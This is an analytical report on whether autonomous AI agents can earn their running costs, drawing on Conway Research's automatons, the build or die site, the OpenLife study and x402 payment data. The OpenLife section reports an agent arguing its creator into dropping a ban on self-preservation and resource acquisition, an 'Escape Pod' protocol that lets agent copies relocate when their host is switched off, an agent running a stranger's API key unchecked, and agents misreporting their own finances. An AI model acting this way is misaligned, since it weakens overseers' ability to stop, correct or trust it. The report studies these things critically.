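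Wen was vague about which agents made money. He said that those with a profitable method, such as trading on the prediction market Polymarket or selling software, had no reason to reveal it because others would copy them. This is plausible, since human traders keep quiet for the same reason, but it means nobody can check whether these agents make money. He expected most agents to fail and a few to do very well, as with start-ups.

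Members of the public nevertheless launched a cryptocurrency token called CONWAY, whose total value briefly passed $11 million before falling steeply. Nancy reports that the coin purportedly passed part of its trading fees to Wen, and that his repeated indirect interactions with it added to the excitement. Any such fees would have been income for Wen, not for the automatons, which were supposed to support themselves by working.

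Christopher wrote in the launch week that it was "yet to be verified" whether Conway Cloud could deliver at any meaningful scale. Buterin objected to the whole direction, while Wen maintained that it was safer to build such agents in the open. Little seems to have happened after that, and the Conway Research release list ends on 27 February, ten days after the launch. The code is public and other developers have kept copies, so automatons may still be running somewhere. The claim that any of them earned enough to cover its costs rests on Wen's statements in the first week, which didn't identify a specific automaton.

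### Charging every model call to the agent

The site build or die let customers try the same experiment without running any software. A customer wrote a goal, picked one of more than 30 models and paid a deposit. According to build or die's *Autonomous AI Agents*, the agent then got a virtual machine, a wallet on the Base blockchain, a public web address, a browser and an email account. It could put a service online and charge for it through x402, and the site took no commission. The cheapest plan cost $3 a month, which would take 300 one-cent sales to cover. Model calls were extra, and the site deducted them from the agent's deposit at OpenRouter's prices.

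A label on each agent's page showed how long its funds would last. An agent with weeks left was "thriving", one with less than a day was "critical", and one with nothing had 24 hours in which its owner could rescue it. If the owner didn't, the site deleted the machine and kept the profile as a memorial.

Agents on expensive models ran out of money much sooner. The site estimated that a lightly used agent on Claude Haiku would cost $3 to $15 a month, and a busy one on Claude Opus or GPT-5 $200 to $2,000. *paid-apijj*, a page on build or die, describes an agent on Claude Opus 4.6 that had less than a day's funding left after waking six times. Raven, the site's maker, mentions in *build or die* another agent that spent $11 a day on Claude Sonnet and lasted less than a week.

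*AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups* (2026), on the site build or die, answers the question of whether an agent can earn money with "Yes — and many do", but the April accounts on the same page are less encouraging. The eight public agents with the highest spending had used $51.73 over 3,268 cycles, about 1.6 cents a cycle. Their deposits were $15 each, plus a few extra cents for all but one. The extra is probably revenue, because for three agents whose sales also appear on the page, it matches the number of calls sold, at a cent each, to within one call. Across all eight agents it totals $1.02, about 2% of their spending.

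Bridge-tracker, which reported on transfers between blockchains, had sold the most calls, 32 in 37 days. It needed to sell 696 to cover the $6.96 it had spent.

The agent behind build or die's *token-info* ran on a cheap model, Grok 4.1 Fast, and sold facts about cryptocurrency tokens. Its posts show that it opened at 5 cents a call, found no buyers and cut the price to 1 cent. It still found none, so it made the service free. Later it charged 1 cent, then 2, then 1 again. It also added features, rewrote its landing page and announced each change as a milestone. After 350 cycles it had made three sales, for a total of 3 cents. The site still rated it as thriving, because the rating depended on how long the deposit would last.

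By June, according to build or die's *Live Bots*, 14 agents were running and had gone through 10,906 cycles and handled 324 calls to their services. If each call had brought in a cent, the agents would have earned $3.24, compared with about $170 spent at April's cost per cycle.

The choice of products surely contributed to this. Many of the agents sold data about Base, such as token prices, transaction fees or the amounts held in lending schemes, and collected much of it from free public sources such as the price site CoinGecko, so they saved a customer a little work at most. Their main customers were other agents on the site that were building similar products. One agent, news-digest, reported 55 calls from other bots and listed payments from outside the site as its next goal.

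### How the agents died

The site kept a public graveyard. build or die's *The Graveyard* (2026) counted 66 dead agents in May. The 20 on its first page lasted between 5 and 950 cycles, with a median of 112:

| Cause on the agent's entry | Agents | Cycles survived | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget exhausted | 6 | 152 to 950 | 212.5 |
| Killed by user | 5 | 7 to 239 | 36 |
| No cause given | 9 | 5 to 653 | 67 |

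The nine agents with no recorded cause of death all died in February or March, and the others all died in late April or May, so the site presumably began recording causes between those periods. Twenty entries are less than a third of the total and not a random sample. Even so, owners ended nearly as many of these runs as lack of money did, and usually much sooner, so an agent's survival also depended on its owner's patience. One owner switched off an agent called paid-api-2 just after it received its first call.

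Each entry has an epitaph, and the same few failures recur across them. Some agents got stuck in a loop. One called qwentest kept repeating a final test of a service that already worked, until the end of its 413 cycles. An agent called spainer received warnings that it was repeating itself but changed course too late. Another spent its time on tool calls that never executed, then switched to a completely different approach that didn't execute either.

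Other agents finished a product but had no buyers. The longest-running, base-bridge, had no callers in 950 cycles. Annabot-nlp had five callers, who all used the service for free. An agent called site-where spent $2.61 building a site that would pay people $5 for each advertisement they watched. Nobody visited the site, but the payments would have been ruinous if people had.

The epitaphs are weak evidence about any single case. The site describes them as the agents' last words, but at least some seem to have been written after the agents stopped running, by a person or, more likely, another model. According to deepseek2's epitaph, the agent left no final message. Another epitaph is a complaint about being unplugged in mid-sentence, which an agent could hardly have written beforehand. The cycle counts and recorded causes are probably more reliable.

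The main argument build or die gives for its rule is that an agent without a budget tends to go on checking and summarising forever, whereas one that must pay or die finishes things, and does so faster than the same model on an ordinary subscription. The site gives no figures for agents on subscriptions. Its own graveyard contains agents that kept checking until their money ran out, so the rule doesn't always prevent the habit, though it may reduce it. Testing this would require giving the same model the same goals with and without the rule and comparing the results.

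### The sales of theking

The site had closed by October. build or die's *Autonomous AI Agents with Real Budgets* says "Season One is offline" and asks visitors whether another season would be worthwhile. Any agent that still had money presumably stopped too, since its machine and web address belonged to the site.

The same page presents one agent, theking, as the story of the season. Its owner had told it to dominate the site's leaderboard. On its third day it launched a service that sold information about tokens for one cent a call. On day 11 it agreed on its first joint offer with another agent, price-feed, and on day 20 it received ten partnership proposals. By day 26, after 464 cycles, it had ten partnerships and had sold 49 calls, all to other bots.

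If each call sold for the advertised one cent, theking earned 49 cents. The page doesn't list the agent's costs. At the average for the eight agents in the April accounts, 464 cycles would have cost a little over $7, so it would have needed about fifteen times the sales to break even. In Raven's favourite story about the site, an agent whose owner had deployed it to trade cryptocurrency couldn't at first find its funds, so it built a trading-signal service, priced it at 2 cents a call and emailed another bot to offer it. This cost 47 cents, which would have taken 24 sales to recover, and Raven doesn't mention any.

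The buyers were also bots, and each agent on the site started with a deposit from its owner or the $5 credit that the site gave new customers. When theking sold a call to another agent, a cent moved from an account funded by one sponsor to an account funded by another. The sellers were buyers too, and theking was one of token-info's first three customers. Such trade can keep one agent running at another's expense, but the group gains no money and still has to pay for model calls.

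One person, perhaps someone at the site, probably started all eight agents in the April accounts together, since all were 37 days old and each had apparently begun with $15. In that case, much of the trade among them only moved money between one owner's accounts.

The sales may still be genuine, since a bot may buy a price feed because it needs one. But purchases by outside customers spending their own money would be much better evidence that the service was worth a cent, and the site's records don't identify any such purchases.

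### Looking for paid work elsewhere

Agents that looked for work on the wider internet ran into identity checks. One agent, Aurora, describes its search in the blog post *I'm an Autonomous AI Trying to Earn a Living on the Internet*. It says that it runs on Claude Opus, that a program wakes it every few minutes, and that it has a £200 budget and one instruction from its creator, "Do as you please." After 128 sessions it had earned nothing and had $8.70 left, apparently from $10 in USDC that its creator had sent it.

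In 48 hours, by its own count, the agent built 14 services for extracting data from websites, wrote 17 blog posts, published a software package, set up a server that charged through x402 and applied to nine publications that pay for articles. It had more trouble selling its work. The freelance marketplace Upwork required a video check. Gumroad, where people sell digital products, required proof of identity, as did the payment company behind a site that offers rewards for fixing software. Reddit removed 25 of the agent's 26 comments, probably as spam.

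Aurora concluded that cryptocurrency was the only way for an agent to earn money on its own. Its wallet let it receive payments but brought in no customers. Marketplaces made for agents were broken or tiny; one had 19 agents and four open requests. Aurora's best prospect was a $1,000 prize on Superteam Earn, a site that lets agents register automatically, and it was still working on its entry when it wrote the post.

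Aurora reported all of this about itself, and only its creator could confirm the figures. The post is also an advertisement, since it ends by offering Aurora's services as a programmer. That is a reason to exaggerate how much Aurora had built, but not to invent a lack of income. The creator was paying for Aurora's upkeep, and nothing in the post suggests that Aurora would stop running if the $8.70 ran out.

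*I deployed an AI agent to chase a $5,000 bounty*, a human developer's log on the entrepreneurs' forum Indie Hackers, describes an agent that used up 194 credits and earned nothing. It joined a dating show for AI agents, lost at the party game Werewolf and posted philosophy. The developer's explanation is that real economic stakes produce unexpected behaviour. That is possible, but the log covers only one agent, and the same model might have behaved the same way if its credits had been free.

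## OpenLife: a twelve-week field study of six agents

Automaton and build or die left release notes, sales counts and epitaphs, but little record of what an agent did from day to day as its money ran out. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) provides such a record for six agents over about twelve weeks, from late March to mid-June 2026. The researchers work in artificial life, where people try to build systems with some of the properties of living things, and they wanted to know whether an agent could keep itself going on the open internet. Three of them had earlier written the Ethereum contracts that sold pictures and copied themselves.

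OpenLife describes itself as a proof of concept, not a controlled experiment. The researchers repaired and extended the software while the agents were using it, and they ran no agents without a budget for comparison. The logs are good evidence of what the agents did and when, but rarely of why they did it.

### Six agents and a shrinking balance

Two of the agents, sami and uro, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as their model, and two others, liv and ne, used Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agent called "me" used GPT-5.4, and nyx used a local copy of Gemma 4 26B. None of the six had an assigned task. A seventh agent, kei, changed the code under human oversight and did not have to support itself.

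The researchers built the agents on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to tools and chat services and runs it on a schedule. The model keeps no memory between sessions, so it relies on text files, including a SOUL.md like Automaton's, which it can rewrite for its next session. Each model call reduced the agent's balance, and the researchers counted an agent as dead when its balance reached zero.

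At first, the wake-ups alone nearly used up the money. *$600 to Live* (sami openlife, 2026), the agent sami's own account of its first three days, describes how OpenClaw woke it every five minutes through the night. Each time, it read its diary, found nothing to do and wrote that it was going back to sleep. More than 40 of these wake-ups together cost 85 cents of its $1 daily budget. The researchers then lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves. Even so, in a post on its fourth day, sami put the cost of starting a session at 73 cents, so 14 sessions used about half of its daily budget, which was by then much larger.

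An agent that pays for every text token it reads also needs a memory that uses few tokens. The researchers stored each agent's memories as short statements, joined by links that a language model drew and weighted according to meaning. They tested sami's memory with 12 questions. Following the links took 721 text tokens per question, compared with 20,226 for a method that gave the model an index of the whole memory. Another model rated the linked memory's answers slightly more relevant, at 2.53 out of 3 against 2.36, without knowing which method had produced each answer, but 12 questions are too few to establish a difference in quality.

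The main analysis covers about 10,500 messages that the agents posted on the chat service Discord and about 70,000 turns, each a single output from an agent's model. The researchers also kept budget logs, memory files and a history of changes to the code.

### Five dollars of income

No agent earned enough to keep running before its $600 starting balance ran out. From 9 May, the researchers kept the agents running with a basic income of $15 a day, which in effect suspended the survival rule.

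The paper doesn't state whether each agent had its own $600 or all six shared it. According to sami's posts, sami had its own. *$600 to Live* describes the sum as sami's budget for thirty days, after which its creator told it to "earn your own living or die". *What $15 a Day Buys You* (samiopenlife) likewise treats the $15 as one agent's allowance. The other agents probably had the same terms, in which case the basic income cost the researchers up to $90 a day.

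Around day 79, sami collected some of its essays into a short book, and on day 85 a stranger bought it for $5. Masumori and colleagues describe this as the first income that any of the agents earned outside a task the researchers had assigned. The sale brought in as much as eight hours of basic income. By then sami had received about $1,200, the original $600 plus roughly six weeks of basic income. If sami spent all of that, the sale recovered about 0.4% of its costs, compared with about 2% for the eight agents in build or die's April accounts.

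The agent's own accounts are less reliable. It put its total spending at $870 on day 58 and at $2,370 on day 79, in *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* (samiopenlife). The first figure is 58 days at $15 and the second is 79 days at $30, so it apparently multiplied its age by what it thought its daily budget was. Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026), in *Conversable Complexity*, warn that agents' reports about themselves can be incomplete or deceptive, and recommend checking them against other evidence. Both of sami's posts also mention $50 for building a bot for a client, which the OpenLife paper leaves out. The researchers may have arranged that job, or sami may have got it wrong. Even if the payment was genuine, sami's income was less than 5% of its costs.

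The books kept selling slowly. *What It's Like When the Fourth Volume Sells* (samiopenlife) reports eleven sales by 12 August, totalling $55, which would cover less than four days at $15 a day. One reader had bought each of the first three volumes, according to *What It's Like When the Third One Sells* (samiopenlife, 2026). The agent couldn't set up the storefront and payment processing for the fourth volume itself, and it credits Masumori with doing so. The store was on Gumroad, the site that had asked Aurora for proof of identity.

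The researchers stayed closely involved and paid to keep the agents running, including sami, but a more flattering, inaccurate version of the story has since circulated on X. According to Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later*, the researchers walked away, five agents died and sami survived by freelancing.

### Why the agents earned so little

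Masumori and colleagues give two causes, one of which is weak self-direction. They found that models competent at solving the problems they are given are much worse at finding problems whose solution would help them survive. They suggest having one layer of the system set goals and pass concrete tasks to another. Developers have released stronger models since the spring, so this weakness may already matter less.

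The other cause is that websites shut agents out. They require a phone number or a solved CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to tell people from programs), and logins break in ways an agent can't fix. According to sami, the blogging site dev.to banned it after about 30 days, the Japanese site Zenn suspended it, and another Japanese site, Qiita, limited how often it could post.

*Week 1* (sami openlife, 2026) reports 32 articles in seven days and three code submissions to one project in 20 minutes, shortly before GitHub banned the account. A person who behaved like this might well have lost the account too, so these bans were not simply discrimination against software. Identity checks also don't explain sami's failure to find work on marketplaces made for agents. On NEAR Agent Market, buyers rejected all of its bids, and on ClawGig its listing brought no jobs. Either sami wasn't offering anything buyers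 wanted, or there were hardly any buyers. Either problem would limit its income even if every website let it in.

It is also unclear how much of the agents' better judgement was their own. Masumori and colleagues say they left day-to-day behaviour undirected, and credit the agents with moving from mass posting to writing that only they could produce. The agent had already planned to write fewer and better articles, but its diary for the sixth day records that someone told it to stop summarising the news and write about itself. The resulting essay drew more than 200 views, compared with three at most for its news articles. Later that day, according to *Day 6* (sami openlife), someone told it that it was too complacent about having no income, so it started looking for paid coding work. That evening it accepted a place at Their Inc., a company Masumori belongs to.

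### A key from a stranger

To find customers, the agents had to read messages from strangers, and some of these messages changed what the agents did. In the most serious case, liv received an unsolicited email containing an API key, a password that gives a program access to an online service. It used the key in a command on its machine before checking who had sent the email. No serious harm followed. In a more innocent case, sami built a small browser game largely because someone on a forum had asked for one.

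A program that looks for income is particularly exposed to this, because ignoring every unknown sender would protect it from fraud but also lose it potential customers. The agents responded by recording a trust level for each contact and checking results themselves instead of accepting claims. When one agent discovered that a marketplace for freelance work was a scam, it flagged the site to warn the others. Masumori and colleagues compare this to an immune system. They don't report how often the agents were tricked before and after the agents began keeping these records, so it is hard to tell how well the records worked.

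The agents also tried to check whether another agent was autonomous or was a person pasting in a model's output. They adopted a three-part test proposed by sami. An agent had to pass an authentication check unaided, show a continuous record of running on its own budget, and obtain signatures from established agents that recognised it. To provide these signatures, agents signed hashes of one another's memories. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. The signatures can show that other agents recognised a particular memory, but not that nobody was directing the agent. The budget record is even weaker evidence of autonomy, since people were supplying the budgets.

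Under the Escape Pod protocol, one of their designs, an encrypted copy of an agent may move elsewhere if the group agrees that the machine hosting the agent has died. As the paper describes it, the protocol does not distinguish between a machine that has failed and one that its owner has switched off, which bears on whether people can stop such agents. The paper reports no use of the protocol.

### The instruction that the researchers removed

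OpenClaw's default instructions were a poor fit for an agent that had to earn its living. They described the agent as a personal assistant with no independent goals and told it to "not pursue self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition, or power-seeking". In a copy of OpenClaw's code, the same section also tells the agent to comply with requests to stop and never to bypass safeguards. OpenClaw's documentation page *System prompt* describes these lines as advisory, because they guide the model but don't prevent it from doing anything.

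In late April the researchers removed the assistant description and the ban. They told the agents they were "artificial life, living in the real world", and relabelled the two sides of the transcripts from Assistant and User to Self and Other. They don't say whether they kept the lines about stopping.

The researchers sorted the Discord messages into reactions, sent within 15 minutes of someone else's message, and spontaneous messages, sent after a longer silence. Nearly all the early messages were reactions. After the new instructions, spontaneous messages rose steeply and eventually made up most of the total. Masumori and colleagues concede that the rewording plausibly caused much of this change and that they can't separate its effect from behaviour that emerged on its own.

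The evidence therefore doesn't show that the budget caused the rise, and the timing suggests, if anything, that it didn't. The survival rule was in force from the start, yet for the first month the agents mostly responded to others. The share of spontaneous messages also stayed high after 9 May, when the basic income had removed the threat, although the total fell. The timing isn't conclusive, because the first balances were probably running out at about the time the instructions changed. The researchers were also merging each agent's separate chat sessions into one and adding background processes that suggested things to do.

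The agent's own account makes the timing less clear. sami openlife writes in *My System Prompt Said 'Don't Try to Survive.'* that its creator showed it the ban on day 5, at the end of March. By then it had set 47 alarms to wake itself and applied for paid work. Asked what should change, it recommended dropping the bans on self-preservation and resource acquisition but keeping those on replication and power-seeking. It says it and its creator edited the prompt together that day. The researchers may have changed sami's instructions first and the other agents' four weeks later. If so, the "before" period already included one agent with altered instructions.

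The post reasonably argues that the old prompt was incoherent, because an agent can't easily obey a ban on acquiring resources when its creator has told it to earn its living or die. But sami also admits that an AI arguing for looser restrictions is a classic warning sign. OpenClaw's default section tells agents not to persuade anyone to disable safeguards. Here an agent helped persuade its creator to remove one, although the creator had asked for its opinion.

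The agents could also learn that they were part of an artificial-life experiment, since the researchers didn't hide it, and several agents discussed the research. Some of their writing about survival may therefore reflect what they had read about the project. Over the same period, the topics of their self-directed work grew more distinct, while their Discord conversations stayed similar. For instance, sami wrote essays, while uro composed more than a thousand pieces of music. Survival pressure isn't needed to explain this divergence either, because the agents had different memories and projects, and in most cases different models.

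### No harmful escalation, under supervision

Masumori and colleagues report that they have not seen the agents pursue harmful escalation, seize resources or try to get around their containment. This is mildly reassuring, since the agents had network access, could run commands and no longer had an instruction against preserving themselves. The group also had reason to look for such behavior, because it had earlier found in a simulation that agents short of resources sometimes attacked competitors.

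The researchers say that this is no guarantee of safety. People metered the agents' resources, monitored their behaviour and could halt any of them. A well-supervised agent has fewer chances to do harm and less to gain from trying. The researchers suggest that depending on people in this way may help keep agents stable, but the study can't distinguish a stable agent from one that had no opportunity to do harm. The agents also faced no sustained threat. From 9 May an agent could earn nothing and still receive $15 the next day, so for nearly half the study the agents had little reason to do anything desperate.

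The report also depends on what the researchers noticed. They don't describe a systematic search for harmful acts in the 70,000 turns or say what they would have counted as one, and they didn't set out to provoke any. Najarro and colleagues describe another deployment of six OpenClaw agents, *Agents of Chaos*, run as a safety test, in which unsafe instructions and destructive behaviour spread from agent to agent. OpenLife's better record may be partly due to how its researchers built and supervised the agents, but they also put the agents under less strain.

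### Whether a bank balance is a metabolism

Masumori and colleagues call the budget a metabolism. In the tradition they work in, a living system's actions are good or bad for it because they help or hinder its survival. They argue that a budget puts an agent in a similar position, because every model call uses up part of the budget that keeps the agent running, so it matters to the agent whether the call was worth making. They report that agents responded to the pressure by saving, waiting, being more selective and changing strategy.

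The OpenLife agents depended on outside money much as a caged animal depends on its keeper for food, and hunger is still bad for the animal. The main difference is what happens when the supply runs out. An animal that gets no food starves to death, and its keeper can't decide otherwise. When an OpenLife agent's balance reached zero, the model and the server still worked, and the agent stopped only if the researchers enforced their own rule. On 9 May they chose to keep the agents going. After that, according to sami, an agent that overspent stopped only until its budget reset at 7 a.m. Tokyo time.

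An empty threat can change what a model does, but that doesn't show that running out of money is bad for the agent in the way starvation is bad for an animal.

Masumori and colleagues accept that their agents fall short of two stricter standards, operational closure and autopoiesis, and claim only partial steps toward the first. A system has operational closure when its processes form a network in which each depends on others and helps keep others going. Autopoiesis, a term from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, means that a system continually produces the parts and processes that make it up. A living cell's chemistry, for example, makes the membrane that holds that chemistry together. An OpenLife agent does something slightly similar when it rewrites the files that shape its next session, but it doesn't make its model, its server or the electricity they run on. Breaking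 even wouldn't make an agent autopoietic, because it would still buy its computing from companies that could refuse to sell.

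## Whether agents can earn what they cost: payment data and work tests

The agents at build or die and OpenLife earned back at most a few per cent of what they cost, but those records cover only a few small groups. Broader evidence can help show whether such failures are typical and whether they will last. Public blockchains record every x402 payment, so analysts can add up the money that programs pay each other, although they can't see who or what controls an account. Tests of paid work show whether an agent can do a job well enough, but not whether anyone would have hired it, because the testers supply the job.

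### How much money moves over x402

*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), published in September by the blockchain analytics company TRM Labs, found about $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments on the Base, Solana and Polygon blockchains since May 2025, an average of 26 cents. Chainalysis, a rival company, published *North America: Inside the Growth of Agentic Commerce* in October, covering payments on Base. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that Chainalysis's running total rose from about 1,500 payments in mid-2025 to more than 138 million by the third quarter of 2026. More than 87% of the payments were for less than 10 cents. *Coinbase's x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) gives the total as 138.5 million.

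Several other totals have been published. TFTC's *95% of Agentic Payment Value Now Flows Above $1, Chainalysis Data Shows* (2026) cites one from Coinbase, and OpenZeppelin (2026) quotes one from the cryptocurrency firm Keyrock. Visa gives an "adjusted" value, presumably after removing activity it considered artificial. The largest total by far is in *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), from the data company Bitquery.

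| Count | Coverage | Payments | Value | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM Labs (Hodge) | Three blockchains, May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |
| Chainalysis (Ishtiaque) | Base, to the third quarter of 2026 | 138.5 million | – | – |
| Coinbase (TFTC) | To April 2026 | 165 million | $50 million | 30 cents |
| Keyrock (OpenZeppelin) | May 2025 to April 2026 | 176 million | $73 million | 41 cents |
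| Visa | From May 2025 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |
| Bitquery | Five blockchains, August 2026 only | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion | $142 |

The analysts covered different months and blockchains, and they defined an x402 payment differently. Hodge included only payments submitted by known facilitators. An earlier Chainalysis count covered wallets that interacted with x402 on Base, according to crypto.news. Bitquery counted every USDC payment that used the kind of signed authorisation x402 relies on. Shops, trading venues and bridges (services that move money from one blockchain to another) also use this method, and a single bridge accounted for 88% of the dollar value Bitquery counted. Without that bridge, the August total falls to $317 million, much of it from trading and ordinary transfers between people.

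The averages are also misleading, because a few large payments raise them. TFTC, citing Chainalysis data, reports that payments above $1 made up 95% of the value on Base. If the same were true of TRM's total, the remaining payments would average a little over 1 cent, roughly in line with Bitquery's August median for Base of 0.6 cents. An agent selling small services over x402 should therefore plan on about a cent a sale, as most of the agents on build or die did.

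### How analysts tell an agent from a script

A payment record doesn't show whether a language model decided to make the payment. A scheduled script that buys the same weather forecast every hour leaves the same record as an agent. Chainalysis chose to study x402 because Coinbase had designed it for commerce between agents, so in calculating its total, Chainalysis in effect treated use of the protocol as a sign of an agent.

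Hodge tried to separate the two. He first removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers. That left $25.62 million, a little under half of the money. He then applied two tests to the payers:

- **The permissive test** counts a payer as a possible agent if a facilitator submitted its payments, they averaged less than a dollar, and the amounts varied.
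- **The strict test** also requires the pattern to last for months, and the payer must either appear in the ERC-8004 register of agents or have paid more than one seller.

On the permissive test, agents made up 7.5% of the remaining money, or about $1.9 million over some 16 months, which is 3.6% of everything TRM counted. On the strict test, they made up 0.6%, or about $154,000 over the same period, which is 0.3% of everything TRM counted. Hodge estimates that agents spent roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026, and says the number of active agents peaked in the middle of the year and then fell.

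These tests probably miss some real agents. Hodge acknowledges that an agent that keeps buying one service at a fixed price looks like a script. The screen for sellers with few buyers also removes very small businesses, which would include many of the agents on build or die. But a script that buys from a service with variable prices could pass the permissive test. The range is a better guide than either end, and even its top is a small fraction of the headline total.

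Bitquery used a different method, classifying payments by size and destination, and reached a similar conclusion. Two repeating patterns made up 83% of the payments it attributed to agents. On Base, one wallet sent 13.2 million payments of about 0.7 cents each to a single address in 52 days. On Polygon, a few hundred addresses sent 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent to a few dozen others. The first pattern could be a program buying something useful three times a second, and the second could be someone moving money between their own addresses, but neither looks like a market that a new seller could enter.

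Outside those two patterns, Bitquery found about 2.2 million agent payments a month, spread over thousands of buyers and sellers. At a cent each, they would total $22,000. Solana's market may be healthier. On one day in August, more than 15,000 accounts covered the fees for over 800,000 payments of a cent or less, and no seller received more than 5.4% of them. But Solana has no marker for this type of payment, so the count includes spam and other tiny transfers, and Bitquery is less sure of it than of its other figures.

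Chainalysis found real growth, but mostly in spending. The median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes. About 90% of the active wallets that Chainalysis tracked for this measure received another deposit within 30 days, up from 71% a year earlier. Grigera Naón describes these deposits as allowances that developers give agents to buy data, computing and code tools. An agent's purchases may be worth far more to its developer than they cost, but that value doesn't appear as income in the agent's wallet.

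### What the sellers took in

For an agent that has to support itself, its own sales matter more than the total number of payments. Bitquery found 54,383 addresses on Base that received at least one payment in August. The median address took in $2.50 that month, and two in five took in less than a dollar. The hypothetical agent with running costs of $3 a day needs about $90 a month. The median seller's income would not have covered even build or die's cheapest server plan, which cost $3 a month before any model calls.

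Most seller addresses also fell out of use quickly. Of the 80,642 that received a payment in July, fewer than 6% received one in August. This may overstate how many sellers quit, because a seller that creates a new address for each customer looks like many sellers who each stopped after one sale. Busier addresses were much more likely to last. Of the 985 with between 10 and 99 payments in July, 71% were still selling in August, as were 97% of the 95 with at least 1,000. This leaves a core of about 1,000 regular sellers. Bitquery can't tell how many of them are agents, and established companies selling data or computing seem more likely than agents to attract thousands of payments.

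The size of the market gives another rough limit. If all the spending that Hodge attributes to agents in a month went to agents costing $3 a day, it would support between 55 and 120 of them. The permissive test would raise this to about 1,300, still far fewer than the 18,000 automatons registered soon after Conway Research's launch. People and ordinary scripts can also buy from agents, so the limit applies only to sales between agents. But it shows that few agents could yet cover their costs by selling to one another, even ignoring that sponsors supply most of the buyers' money.

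Transaction costs are a noticeable share of such small sales. Bitquery estimates that network fees are about a fifth of a typical payment on Base, though the facilitator pays them. Coinbase's charge of a tenth of a cent would be about a sixth of the median payment. Companies that handle larger payments have done better. One processor on Base charged shops about 1% and earned $59,295 in August, more than five times the top of Hodge's range for agents' total monthly spending.

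### The rise in ability

Agents have become much better at paid work while these payments have stayed small. The best evidence is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It tests agents on freelance projects that people had already been paid to complete, in fields such as architecture, game development and 3D animation. An agent's score is the share of projects on which judges rate its work at least as good as the professional's.

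The best agent in October 2025, Manus, scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high-effort setting, about sixteen times Manus's score, and about 21% for both its earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues had listed agents' difficulty with complete freelance jobs as an obstacle to self-funding, citing the 2.5% figure. That obstacle is now much smaller, and experience with the models of early 2026 is a poor guide to what an agent could produce today.

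### From a success rate to a profit

A success rate is only one part of an agent's expected revenue. For freelance work, the revenue side of the break-even condition can be written as:

E[R] = n × h × s × p

Here n is the number of jobs the agent applies for, h is the chance that a client hires it and can pay it, s is the chance that it does the work well enough, and p is the price. The Remote Labor Index measures s. It sets h to 1, because every agent in the test gets every job.

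If a job pays $200, about the median price of the projects in the index, and the client pays only for acceptable work, an agent with a 2.5% success rate earns an average of $5 per attempt. At 5 cents a step, it breaks even only if it uses no more than 100 steps. An agent with a 41.3% success rate earns $82.60 on average and can afford 1,652 steps, or 413 if each step costs 20 cents. Long projects use many steps, and each step costs more as the record grows, so inference could still consume the margin on a difficult job. But the improvement in ability lets an agent that gets hired spend far more on compute for each job.

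Applying for jobs also costs money. If the agent wins one job per 50 applications and spends ten steps on each application, it pays $25 for every job it wins. A freelancer whose clients rejected nearly six jobs in ten would also get bad reviews and fewer offers, so a low s eventually reduces h. And if a marketplace requires a video check that the agent can't pass, as Upwork did with Aurora, h is zero there however high s is.

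An agent can also lose money on failures that don't end in a clear rejection. Qu and colleagues point out that because an agent works from its own earlier output, a small mistake early in a long job can spread through the rest. The agent then pays for all the steps after the mistake and perhaps for a second attempt. They also complain that the field lacks good benchmarks covering both revenue and running costs.

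ClawWork, a simulation that researchers at the University of Hong Kong released in February 2026, gives an agent $10 and charges it for its text tokens while it works through professional tasks from GDPval, a set that OpenAI assembled from 44 occupations. A second model grades each result, and the agent's pay depends on the grade, the time a person would need and the usual US wage for the occupation. ClawWork's developers advertised earnings of more than $10,000 within hours. At human wages, then, inference is a minor expense for a capable agent. But the wages were simulated, so no client had to find, trust or pay the agent, and no rival offered to do the task for less.

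Qu and colleagues mention one case in which a platform did pay. A developer named Benavides reported that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly 10 cents a post. Ten cents would buy two steps at 5 cents each, or about 80 steps on Haiku 5.5. They also cite reported running costs of about $1 an hour for the model MiniMax M2.5. At that rate, an agent running around the clock would spend about $168 a week, so the blog could have made a small profit. This is a single self-reported case, and the income depends on a platform continuing to pay for mass-produced posts.

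### A shop with customers provided

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in business tasks, gave an agent a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, so it did not have to find customers. Andon Labs had previously tested models on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business. In the first trial, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (June 2025), an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers for about a month, while people handled the physical work.

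The shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, let customers talk it into discounts, and did not accept an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost about $15. These were failures of business judgement, since the agent had a steady supply of customers and a way to take payment.

The second trial went better, and *Project Vend: Phase two* (December 2025) reported that weeks with a negative margin had largely disappeared. Anthropic had switched to newer Claude models, given the agent better tools for tracking stock and costs, and made it check prices and delivery times before answering customers. These procedures seem to have mattered at least as much as the addition of a second agent as chief executive, which was itself often generous with customers. A similar machine in the offices of The Wall Street Journal lost hundreds of dollars that month after reporters persuaded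 the agent to give things away.

These trials are good evidence that an agent can run a small business at a trading profit when it has customers, premises and people to stock the shelves. They don't show that an agent can pay for its own compute, because Anthropic's reports on them don't give the cost of the model calls. Anthropic's staff were also unusual customers, since many of them were testing what they could get away with. The models were much weaker than those of late 2026, so a new trial would probably go better.

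### Competition from other agents

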